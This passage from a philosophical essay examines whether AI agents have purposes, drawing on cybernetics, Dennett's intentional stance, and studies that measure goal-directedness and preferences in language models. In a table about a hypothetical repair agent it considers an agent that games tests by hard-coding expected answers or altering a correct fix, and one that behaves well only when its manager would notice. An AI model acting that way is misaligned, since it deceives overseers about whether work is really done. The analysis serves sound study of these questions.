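Even when the goal exists, the same behaviour may fit many results equally well. The torpedo approaches the ship, but it also approaches the ship's captain and the loudest noise in the area. The thermostat keeps both the room and the air around its sensor at 20 degrees.

Disturbing a system can often show which of several candidate goals it has. If the ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable and the torpedo hits the noisemaker instead, the torpedo's goal was the noise. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat, the sensor warms up, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold, so the thermostat was regulating the air near the sensor. Powers (1978), a critic of how psychologists had adopted cybernetics, favoured a general method of this kind. The investigator guesses which quantity a system is controlling, disturbs it, and sees whether the system's actions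 cancel the disturbance. If the quantity changes as much as it would have without the system, the guess was wrong.

This is a good reply, but it tends to relocate goals from the outside world to the device itself. The noisemaker shows that the torpedo was not directed at the ship, and a clever enough engineer could show that it was not directed at the noise either, by feeding matching signals straight into its microphones. Everything a feedback device does may turn out to be directed at a reading on its own instruments. People are sometimes different. A father who wants his daughter to be safe is not satisfied by a forged message saying that she is, and if he begins to suspect the forgery he will ring someone else. We can reasonably say that his goal is her safety because he treats the message as evidence about it and looks for better evidence when he doubts the message. An AI agent with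 several tools might be able to check its information in a similar way, whereas a thermostat has nothing to check its sensor against.

### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology and technology, accused cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking ships, and steering makes it serve that purpose better. That doesn't show that the torpedo has a purpose of its own, since sharpening a knife also makes it serve its owner better without giving the knife a purpose.

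It seems unfair to accuse Rosenblueth and colleagues of simply confusing serving a purpose with having one, because they used the gun to make the same distinction. They claimed that a machine stops merely serving a purpose when it uses feedback. The objection also cannot rest on the fact that the torpedo serves the navy's purpose, since the clerk serves her employer's purpose and has that purpose too.

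But Jonas can still ask why feedback should give a machine a purpose. A full explanation of how the torpedo steers mentions microphones, a rudder and a mismatch between two signals, and doesn't seem to need the torpedo to want anything. In *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Carl Sachs says that Jonas looked for the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view, rather than in scientific explanation. Jonas also connected purpose with the metabolism by which living things keep themselves alive. If purpose does depend on something like experience or metabolism, steering alone isn't enough for it. But these are substantial further claims, and a defender of the feedback account will say that Jonas has offered a different theory of purpose without finding a mistake in theirs.

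### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers who want to know how goal-directed a language model is face a practical version of these problems. Some measures look at how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does, while others simply count successes. But a model that fails at a task may have lacked the ability, or it may have had the ability and not used it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by asking how much of its ability a model puts towards the goal it is given. Their definition amounts to:

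goal-directedness = (score achieved − score from random choices) ÷ (score with full use of ability − score from random choices)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower out of two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of its ability would give 18, and its actual towers average 17. Its goal-directedness is then two thirds, because it gains 2 of the 3 centimetres that its ability could add. A model that measures blocks badly can still score the maximum of 1 if it does as well as its poor measuring allows.

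Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but every reading contained random error, with a typical size of a tenth of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
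- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** solve the same problem and also build the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears in an update.
- **Combined:** do all of this without being told the heights.

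To work out how well a model would do if it used its full ability, they tested the parts of each task separately. For the two-block tower, they first asked a model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. A simulation then took the real block heights from a run, added errors drawn from that record, picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest and calculated their true combined height. They repeated this 10,000 times to find how tall a tower the model should build if it measured as carefully during the whole task as it did when it only had to measure.

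Most models fell short, especially in gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, but didn't do so, and then built towers that were not the best available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models when they had to both plan and build.

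The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about them. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly by having a tower of 15 blocks collapse partway through, after which the model could give up or start again. Willingness to rebuild mostly matched the main scores, though not for the Gemini models. To check whether longer conversations explained the shortfall, they took the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length alone did not explain the shortfall.

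The shortfall is less clearly a lack of purpose. Everitt and colleagues note that they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing speed as well as height. The method also assumes that a model tries as hard as it can on the small tasks. All eight models are now old, and the team left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because these kept making up the simulated world's replies.

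A thermostat would presumably score 1 on this formula, because it has no ability that it fails to use. The measure is informative only about things that can do less than their best. It was not meant to identify which things have purposes, and a high score is no evidence that something has more of a purpose than a thermostat.

A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests plasticity more directly and also examines a model's internal representations. It had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move one square at a time across text maps towards a goal square. The model always chose a best move on open grids, but only about two thirds of the time in the most maze-like ones. Arghal and colleagues then rotated or reflected the maps, or exchanged the start and the goal, which changes the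 moves required but not the difficulty. They found no statistically significant change in performance. One would expect this of a system directed at the goal square rather than one with a habit of, say, moving right.

Other maps included a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. On a map with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in about 67 per cent of runs. It also reached the goal four percentage points less often than on the same map without the key, but over about a hundred pairs of runs that gap could easily be chance.

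Arghal and colleagues also trained small neural networks, called probes, to decode the model's map from its internal activity. The decoded maps were blurry but put the goal in roughly the right place. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded map. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Still, the result suggests that a system can head for where its own map places a goal, even if the goal is somewhere else, as with the cat at the empty mousehole. However, the model may not use the information the probes decoded to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

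### A working program or a passed test

Under ordinary conditions, the repair agent's behaviour fits two goals equally well. It might be trying to make the payments program work, or only to make a test pass. An investigator could distinguish between these goals by creating situations in which they would lead to different behaviour.

| Disturbance | Agent directed at a working program | Agent directed at a passed test |
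|---|---|---|
| Someone installs a faulty test that a correct repair fails | Keeps the repair and reports the fault in the test | Changes the repair until the test passes |
| The test's expected answers turn up in a file the agent can read | Doesn't build them into the code | Writes code that returns those answers |
| The testing tool crashes | Checks some old invoices another way | Waits for the tool or tries to restart it |
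| A supplier reports another double payment after the test has passed | Reopens the job | Treats the job as finished |

No single row would settle the question. An agent might reopen the job because it takes the supplier's message as a new instruction. An agent whose real goal was the manager's approval would behave well in all four cases as long as it expected her to find out, so the investigator would have to vary how likely she is to notice. The answer could also be mixed. GPT-OSS-20B reliably reached the goal square on the easier maps but still got distracted by useless keys, and a coding agent could similarly be drawn to passing tests without that being its only goal.

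The difference matters for reliance because it changes what counts as help. Suppose one reviewer approves almost everything within minutes, and another is slower but finds real flaws. The lenient reviewer is the better choice if the agent only needs an approval on file, but nearly useless if its goal is a program that no thief can exploit. Letting the agent choose between them, with enough time for either, would therefore be another way to find out what its goal is.

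### What this gives the purpose condition

On the goal-directed account, people can check whether an agent meets the purpose condition. An agent has an end if it brings about some result despite a wide range of disturbances, and its reliance is relevant to that end if the other party's help contributes to the result. The repair agent could meet this condition whether or not it is conscious, and no matter who gave it the task. The account also gives some reason to call the end the agent's own, since the agent makes the corrections while the manager is busy with something else.

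A critic will say that this makes the condition far too easy to meet. The thermostat meets it too, because if it has an end, the boiler's help is relevant to that end. Meeting this condition alone would not show that the thermostat relies on the boiler. The thermostat makes no plans, and it would keep signalling to a broken boiler, so it fails even the more modest version of the evaluation condition. The router is harder to exclude, because it stops using a line that no longer works.

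A defender can answer that the router has a purpose but lacks the attitude of reliance, because it hasn't taken it as settled that any line will hold. That may well be true, but it won't satisfy the critic, who doubted that the thermostat had a purpose. An engineer who knows the setting, the sensor and the switch can already predict everything the thermostat will do, and it is hard to see what she would learn from hearing that it also acts in order to keep the room warm.

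## Purposes attributed to make sense of behaviour

The engineer can predict a thermostat from its wiring, but she could read every number inside the repair agent's language model and still have no idea what the agent will do if the reviewer crashes at three o'clock. The manager, who has never seen the model, can make a decent guess. Because the agent is trying to get the program fixed by evening, she expects it to find another reviewer, do the review itself or put off the release. Some philosophers think there is nothing more to having a purpose than the success of guesses like hers.

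### Three ways to predict

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does in knowing what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from an alarm clock's face when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the design stance fails and only the physical stance will work.

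The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's first rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the thing's interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as that somebody lied to it. So the manager can assume that the repair agent knows about the crash, because the error message appeared in its text, but doesn't know what she promised the finance director, because nobody mentioned it.

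Predictions of this kind are usually rough. A chess player often can't tell which move her opponent will make, but perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, and she can ignore the rest. Similarly, the manager can't say which of the three remedies the agent will choose, but she can be fairly sure that it won't do something unrelated, such as redesigning the company's logo.

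Dennett applies the strategy very widely. He describes a clam as believing there is danger and keeping its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. He says gardeners who get late spring storms should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Many of these descriptions sound figurative, and Dennett agrees that some are, but he thinks it hopeless to begin by separating the things that really have beliefs and desires from those that are merely convenient to treat as if they did.

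### From a useful guess to a real purpose

Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. Philosophers call such views interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system needs no particular kind of internal mechanism. The corresponding claim about purposes is that an agent has an end if and only if the best account of its behaviour attributes that end to it.

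This seems to count far too many things as having purposes. Dennett raises the problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it will stay put, which is what it does. Dennett answers that this interpretation adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

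The answer works for the lectern but raises a worry about everything else. If a purpose is real only where people can't predict behaviour as well without it, then purposes seem to depend on how much people know. Dennett develops this worry from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the example, Martians are such good physicists that they can predict every movement of every human body from the particles in it. They can predict what a stockbroker will do without attributing any purposes, just as an engineer can with a thermostat. It would be odd to conclude that stockbrokers have no purposes from a Martian point of view.

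According to Dennett, the Martians would be missing something that exists whether or not anyone notices it. They could predict exactly how a broker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they might not see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, a Martian who calculated every operation in the data centre could predict the repair agent's next message, but might not realise that a model with quite different numbers inside it would also have looked for another reviewer. People choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

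The same reasoning limits how definite purposes can be. Dennett allows that two interpretations may fit someone's behaviour about equally well, and better than any other, and that no further fact then determines which is correct. If an agent sometimes protects the working program and sometimes just gets its test to pass, with no pattern to when it does which, there might be no definite answer about which it is really after, and on this view it would be a mistake to look for one inside the model.

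Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case. It has perhaps half a dozen states that could be called beliefs, and even these are hardly about heat, since an engineer could connect the same device to a tank to regulate its water level. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also checks the weather stripping and buys its own fuel from the cheapest and most reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device anywhere else without rebuilding it, and so harder to interpret its states as about anything other than this room and its temperature.

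Dennett is discussing what the device's beliefs are about, but his last addition also matters for reliance. A thermostat that picks a dealer for being reliable differs from an ordinary one, which never picks its boiler for that reason. A good explanation of the choice would mention both what the thermostat is trying to achieve and what it expects of the dealer. If that explanation is the best one, interpretationists can attribute the purpose and the reliance together. They can do the same for the repair agent when it schedules a release for six on the assumption that the report will have arrived.

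### How much better than chance

Dennett's account of the intentional stance includes no measure of how well the stance works. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) supplies one, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. This measure compares two forecasts of what a system will do, one assuming that the system pursues a stated goal and the other that it picks its actions at random.

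The forecast based on the goal can't simply assume that the system always makes the best choice, because incompetent agents have goals too. So for every level of success the system could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would reach that level. This amounts to assuming that the system is after the goal with a certain competence, and assuming nothing else about it. They then keep whichever of these forecasts fits the system's real choices best. The score is:

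goal-directedness = maximum over forecasts of the average of Σ [log *p*(choice | situation) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *p* is the probability the forecast gave to the choice the system made, *n* is the number of options, and Σ sums over all the decisions in the task. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Their simplest example is a mouse that can move left or right, with a piece of cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best forecast gives a probability of 0.9 to moves towards the cheese and 0.1 to moves away from it. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.325. A coin-toss forecast gives log 0.5, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats.

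| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 |
| 100 per cent | 0.69 |
| 0 per cent | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither is likely to be behaving that way by accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can give a negative score to a system that does worse than chance.

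The measure handles the lectern well, giving it a score of 0, because the lectern has only one option and both forecasts give that option a probability of 1. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its choices can't affect. Easy goals score lower than hard ones, as MacDermott and colleagues found in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to several, an agent that behaved optimally scored lower for reaching it, since more ways of behaving would have done equally well. But the score stayed high when the method searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted better than the one they had given it.

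One of their theorems implies that their method can have difficulty telling ends from means. Suppose that the repair agent's choices can affect next month's payments only through the code it leaves behind. If the method considers every possible goal concerning the code or the payments, the agent must score at least as high for the code as for the payments. An agent that cares only about the payments will therefore look as though it cares about the code for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they can find evidence of a goal without waiting until next month. But the score alone could never show that the code was only a means.

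The score also depends on what the investigator measures. Any system whose situation completely determines its behaviour gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is just to do whatever it does, which is the same problem as in the lectern example. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. The goal has to concern something other than that text, such as whether suppliers get paid once.

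*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this definition has conceptual and technical problems, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Measurements do depend on the investigator's choices, but that doesn't obviously support so strong a conclusion. Once someone has specified a goal, the options and the range of situations, there is an objective answer to how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than chance does.

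A more serious limitation is that doing better than chance is a weak test. A thermostat that always switches the boiler correctly gets the top score for every decision, because a coin toss would be wrong half the time. But the engineer objected that she could predict the thermostat just as well from its wiring. A high score shows that a system's choices fit a goal. It does not show whether a simpler explanation would fit them too. The thermostat's wiring provides one, but nobody has yet produced one for the repair agent that a person could use.

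### What a language model wants

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend an account of language models that they call objective interpretationism. Goldstein explains it in a comment on the blog pauldfr by comparing psychology with geology. On his view, tectonic plates are real exactly when the best geological theory includes them, and it should include them exactly when they help to explain what geologists observe. Psychologists observe behaviour, so a system has beliefs and desires exactly when the best theory of its behaviour attributes them to it. Goldstein thinks that desires understood in this way are no less real than tectonic plates, which nobody thinks are merely "as if" objects.

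The blog's author replied that geologists also infer that plates are units that cause earthquakes and mountains. This is a good point, because Goldstein also says that a system can have desires without structured internal representations. A plate is a slab of rock that geologists could in principle dig up, while a desire might be only a pattern in what the system does. Interpretationists can answer that scientists also accept things like inflation, which isn't a physical object either. But whether a pattern can cause the behaviour that makes it up is a hard question, and the comparison with plates makes it look easier than it is.

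Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks what beliefs and desires, if any, motivate a model's replies. He says that people converse for reasons. For example, someone asks a question because she wants to know something and thinks her hearer may know it. What would the repair agent's reasons be?

One view is that a language model's only purpose is to predict the next token, or fragment of text. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that the reasoning behind this view refutes it. At the lowest level, a language model just multiplies numbers. People call it a next-token predictor because that description captures what its training rewarded, and similar considerations support attributing purposes to it beyond prediction.

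The answer also explains very little as an account of what the agent wants. During training there was a real next fragment to predict, but during the repair there isn't one, because the agent is writing the text itself. If it only wanted its text to be easy to predict, it could write the same word over and over. Even if we know that it will produce a likely continuation, we still need to know which continuations are likely. Continuations in which the payments program gets fixed are likely, but if we say so, we are talking about the repair again.

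Another answer is that the agent wants to help whoever is using it. This explains why it would have accepted nearly any ordinary job that morning, and perhaps why it reports its mistakes. But it is too general to explain what the agent does in the afternoon, since writing the manager a poem might also be helpful. A more specific desire to stop the double payments explains much more of that behaviour. The two answers are compatible. Dennett's rule for such cases is to attribute desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to its other ends.

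*AI Wellbeing* (2025) offers a similar case, in which an AI agent has a series of conversations over a day and a Valentine's Day party gradually takes shape. Without the goal of holding the party, little would connect the conversations or explain why the party came about. This is more convincing than anything a model might say about its own desires, because the evidence is spread over many actions that otherwise look unrelated. The repair agent's searching, testing and scheduling are evidence of the same kind.

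A model might also have no desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, for interpretationists, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and that a system's behaviour may be too disorganised to promote any. On this view, whether a language model has purposes depends on how consistently it behaves.

### Do a model's choices fit together?

Economists and decision theorists usually check whether choices are consistent by trying to assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the chooser always picks the outcome with the higher number. If a model prefers a thorough review to a fast one, and a fast one to a cheap one, it should prefer the thorough one to the cheap one. If it picks the cheap one instead, its choices form a cycle and no set of numbers will fit them.

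Consistent preferences among three outcomes prove little. Someone who answered all three questions by tossing a coin would avoid circular preferences three times out of four. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts. So consistent answers to a long questionnaire can be strong evidence that a model isn't choosing by chance alone.

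Mazeika and colleagues apply this approach to language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). To find out whether models are "merely parroting opinions" or have developed coherent values that shape their decisions, they give models choices across a wide range of scenarios and test whether a consistent utility function can account for the answers. They report that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and conclude that value systems emerge in models without developers programming them in.

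The result is some evidence against the view that models have no preferences at all, but consistency doesn't rule out parroting. Training texts contain plenty of information about what people generally prefer. A more capable model might just be better at working out what most people would say, and most people rank common goods fairly consistently. A well-informed pollster could fill in the questionnaire just as consistently without sharing any of the preferences.

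Dennett observes that speech often forces people to be more specific than their desires were, which suggests another reason for caution. In his example, a customer asks for some baked beans and is asked how many. If he had to give a number, he might say 127, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he came in wanting exactly that many. Similarly, a model that has to choose between two outcomes may give an answer that corresponds to nothing in the rest of its behaviour.

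An investigator can partly test whether a model has a preference by asking the same question in different ways. Suppose a model chooses the thorough reviewer when that option comes first and the fast one when the order changes. It has shown a preference for whichever option comes first, and attributing a preference between reviewers would not help predict its choices. Nor would it help if the model's choice changed when "thorough" was reworded as "slow but careful", unless the new wording gave the model new information. A preference that persists through these changes is more likely to be real.

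But even very stable answers are limited evidence that a model has the preferences it reports. As with goal-directedness, stronger evidence would be that the preferences predict something other than the model's statements of them. For example, a model that says it prefers thorough reviews might also send its own code to a slower, more thorough reviewer when it has the time. An interpretationist has good reason to give such behaviour more weight than questionnaire answers, because a desire that explains only what someone says about her desires doesn't explain much.

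### Who or what has the purpose

People who speak of "a model's preferences" assume that the preferences belong to the model. But while the repair agent works on the payments program, the same trained network may be helping one person advertise a car and another complain about it. If the network has a single set of purposes, it is hard to say what they are, beyond something very general such as doing what people ask.

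Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, considers what it is that people are talking to when they use these systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates:

- the model itself, meaning the trained network, of which there is only one however many people use it;
- a hardware instance, meaning the physical machinery that runs the model;
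- a virtual instance, meaning a running copy of the model whose work may be spread over several machines;
- a thread, meaning the sequence of processing that carries on one conversation, whichever machines do the work.

Congdon thinks this question is reasonably interesting but ultimately unproductive. Chalmers holds that people talking to an AI system are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that particular conversation. He calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him discuss how they behave without deciding whether their beliefs and desires are genuine.

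Goldstein similarly thinks that each conversation is, roughly, its own agent. He suspects that much of the talk about personas comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs and desires for an entire model. Treating each conversation as an agent fits well with interpretationism, which favours whatever unit makes the behaviour easiest to explain. The repair agent's own thread helps to explain why it tested old invoices, but the car advertisement does not. The hardware is an even worse unit, because one machine may work on a hundred threads in a minute and a single thread may move between machines.

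Congdon's question matters when one agent relies on another, because the repair agent and the reviewer may well run on the same model. If the purpose belongs to the model, handing over the review is like leaving oneself a note, and there is no second party to rely on. If each purpose belongs to a thread, there are two agents with different jobs, information and chances of making a mistake. The manager presumably wants a separate review because she thinks of them as two agents. She may be partly wrong, since two threads of the same model are likely to overlook some of the same flaws, but so can two people who trained at the same school.

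Another candidate is the character that a model plays. In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing chatbots as role-playing. They discuss a game in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all of its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits them. So it seems the chatbot never had an object in mind and was only playing the part of someone who did.

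If an agent can play at having an object in mind, perhaps it can also play at having a purpose. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't want anyone dead, but he has desires of his own on stage, such as to perform well. It isn't clear that anything corresponds to the actor when a network plays a repair agent. The performance also has real effects. If an actor playing a plumber really mends the theatre's pipes, and goes out to buy a missing part, he is trying to mend the pipes, whatever else he is doing. Goldstein treats the character as the agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and does not look for a performer behind it.

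The guessing game does show that an agent may not have settled everything it appears to have settled. If the repair agent says it has a backup plan but hasn't written one down, regenerating its next message might produce a different plan. But the release at six is in the schedule and the request is in the reviewer's queue, so every regenerated message would start from the same schedule and request. That gives interpretationists a fairly firm basis for saying that the agent has taken the review as settled, and a reason to be more sceptical about anything that exists only as a claim in its text.

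### Is interpretation too cheap?

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. The lectern reply helps only with things whose behaviour is trivial to predict, and a modern chatbot's behaviour is far from trivial to predict. Since the chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, we should expect that interpreting it as a person with beliefs and desires will often work. On this objection, the interpretation works because the model imitates things that have purposes.

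The objection has some force for short conversations, where imitation and pursuit may look exactly alike, but less for a long task with unexpected obstacles. No text in the model's training described this company's fault, and merely imitating somebody fixing it would not be particularly likely to result in suppliers being paid only once. An imitation that keeps adjusting until the real program works seems to have become an attempt to fix it. DeVita could accept that the agent steers towards a result, as persistence and plasticity require, but deny that this involves anything mental. The remaining dispute would then be whether reliance needs a mental state, which Pettit and Alonso, unlike Marušić, include in their accounts.

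The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder problem in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person up to that length, but only by looking up its replies. A repair agent could work the same way, with an entry for every situation that might arise in an afternoon. The entry for "reviewer crashes at three" would contain the instruction to try another reviewer. Its behaviour would match the ordinary repair agent's at every step, so interpretationists seem to have to say that it too wants the program fixed.

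No one could build such a machine. Even if there were only ten sensible continuations at each of a hundred steps, the table would need 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett says that his criterion, though apparently shallow, severely constrains what goes on inside a genuine believer. Anything of a realistic size that copes with so many situations has to keep track of its surroundings somehow. A language model isn't a table of this kind, because its file is tiny by comparison and it handles situations that nobody listed.

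This shows that the table is no guide to real AI agents, but it doesn't fully answer Block, whose point was that the table is possible in principle and that interpretationism is wrong about it. Some interpretationists may be willing to accept that the table has desires. If no particular internal mechanism is necessary for having desires, as Lederman and Mahowald's formulation allows, then a table could have them.

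Those who find that hard to believe can distinguish predicting behaviour from explaining it. Treating the table as an agent that wants the program fixed would predict its behaviour perfectly, but it may not be the best explanation. The table tries another reviewer only because the people who wrote it worked out in advance that this would be the sensible thing to do, so the purpose that explains the entry is theirs. This reply is more plausible about the table, but it makes purposes depend on where a system's behaviour came from as well as on how it behaves. Two agents with different histories could then differ in whether they have purposes, even if they would do exactly the same things in every situation.

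## Purposes acquired through selection and training

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but hearts aren't for making it. On the etiological account of functions, this is because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping of earlier hearts, not their noise. If history can determine what a heart is for, it might also distinguish the repair agent from Block's table, which behaves the same way only because people worked out every answer beforehand.

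In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. In a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people isn't what the leak is for. Ruth Millikan's version avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying. Hearts descend from earlier hearts that pumped, but the leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks that poisoned people. Her version also explains how a heart can malfunction. A heart too weak to pump is still for pumping, because its ancestors pumped.

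Selection gave the heart a function, but a heart doesn't act for a purpose, so a history of selection can't be enough to give something a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks what kind of history would give a whole system a goal. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action.

### Dretske's learning bird

Imagine a bird that pecks at things as it explores. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, and this strengthens the connection between that state and pecking, until the bird regularly pecks when it sees them. Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action are, in Butlin's summary:

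1. The system has inner states of a certain kind that are correlated with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in such a state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The third condition matters most. If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would rarely have brought food, and the connection would not have formed. Learning therefore makes the state a cause of pecking because of what the state indicates. Dretske concludes that the state represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it thinks there are pellets in front of it.

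A thermostat also has an inner state that indicates cold and switches on a boiler, but an engineer connected that state to the boiler. Evolution made a similar connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Of the three, only the bird behaves as it does because of what happened to it during its own lifetime.

Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or an engineer made the connection. Butlin's partial answer is that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. The repair agent seems to have this, since nobody decided in advance how it should react to this fault. Dretske wrote in 1993 that artificial intelligence could not be genuine, because something artificial cannot be a product of learning. Butlin points out that this is surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five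 years earlier. Although engineers build the network, its connections are formed by training.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. During training, some pattern of activity inside it comes to cause the label "panda" because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. It labels pictures one at a time, and its labels don't affect which picture comes next.

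### What each kind of training selects for

The repair agent's model has probably gone through two very different kinds of training. Developers begin with pretraining, which works like this:

1. A program takes a passage from a huge collection of text and shows the model the beginning.
2. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the fragment that really came next.
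4. It slightly changes the numbers inside the model, in the direction that would have made the real fragment more probable.

After a vast number of repetitions, pretraining leaves the arrangements of numbers that helped to predict text. These may include states that track what a writer was trying to do, because people's aims affect what they write next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) interprets prediction as inferring a writer's intentions and using them to continue the text. But the intentions belong to the writers. The model's predictions, like AlexNet's labels, don't affect its next input, so pretraining can't favour a prediction because of its consequences.

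Reinforcement learning can make an early step more likely because of what it made possible later, even if the step received no reward at the time. Suppose a developer gives a model a broken program to fix. The model opens files, makes changes and runs tests, and each result affects what it sees next. An automatic test or a judge then scores the attempt, and the training program makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

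Butlin explains how this works with Q-learning, a method that researchers used to train a network on Atari video games. The system keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each choice in each situation. After making a choice, it changes that estimate in the direction of an error:

error = reward received + γ × (estimate for the best next choice) − (estimate for the choice just made)

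The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the system is playing a game where it can take either an apple worth 1 point or a key worth nothing that opens a door worth 10. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each error in full. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for the key rises to 9, and it will now choose the key over the apple. Developers usually train language models with other methods, but those also strengthen early choices that lead to later rewards.

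*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this order of training with animal evolution. Brains evolved to control behaviour, and prediction is a by-product. Developers train a language model for prediction first and then adapt it for control by adding tools. The resulting system may still have goals, but they would have to come from the later stages or from the model's instructions.

### Butlin's conditions for having a goal

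Picking up the key has what Butlin calls instrumental value, because it contributes to later reward. On his account, something is an agent if and only if:

1. it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning;
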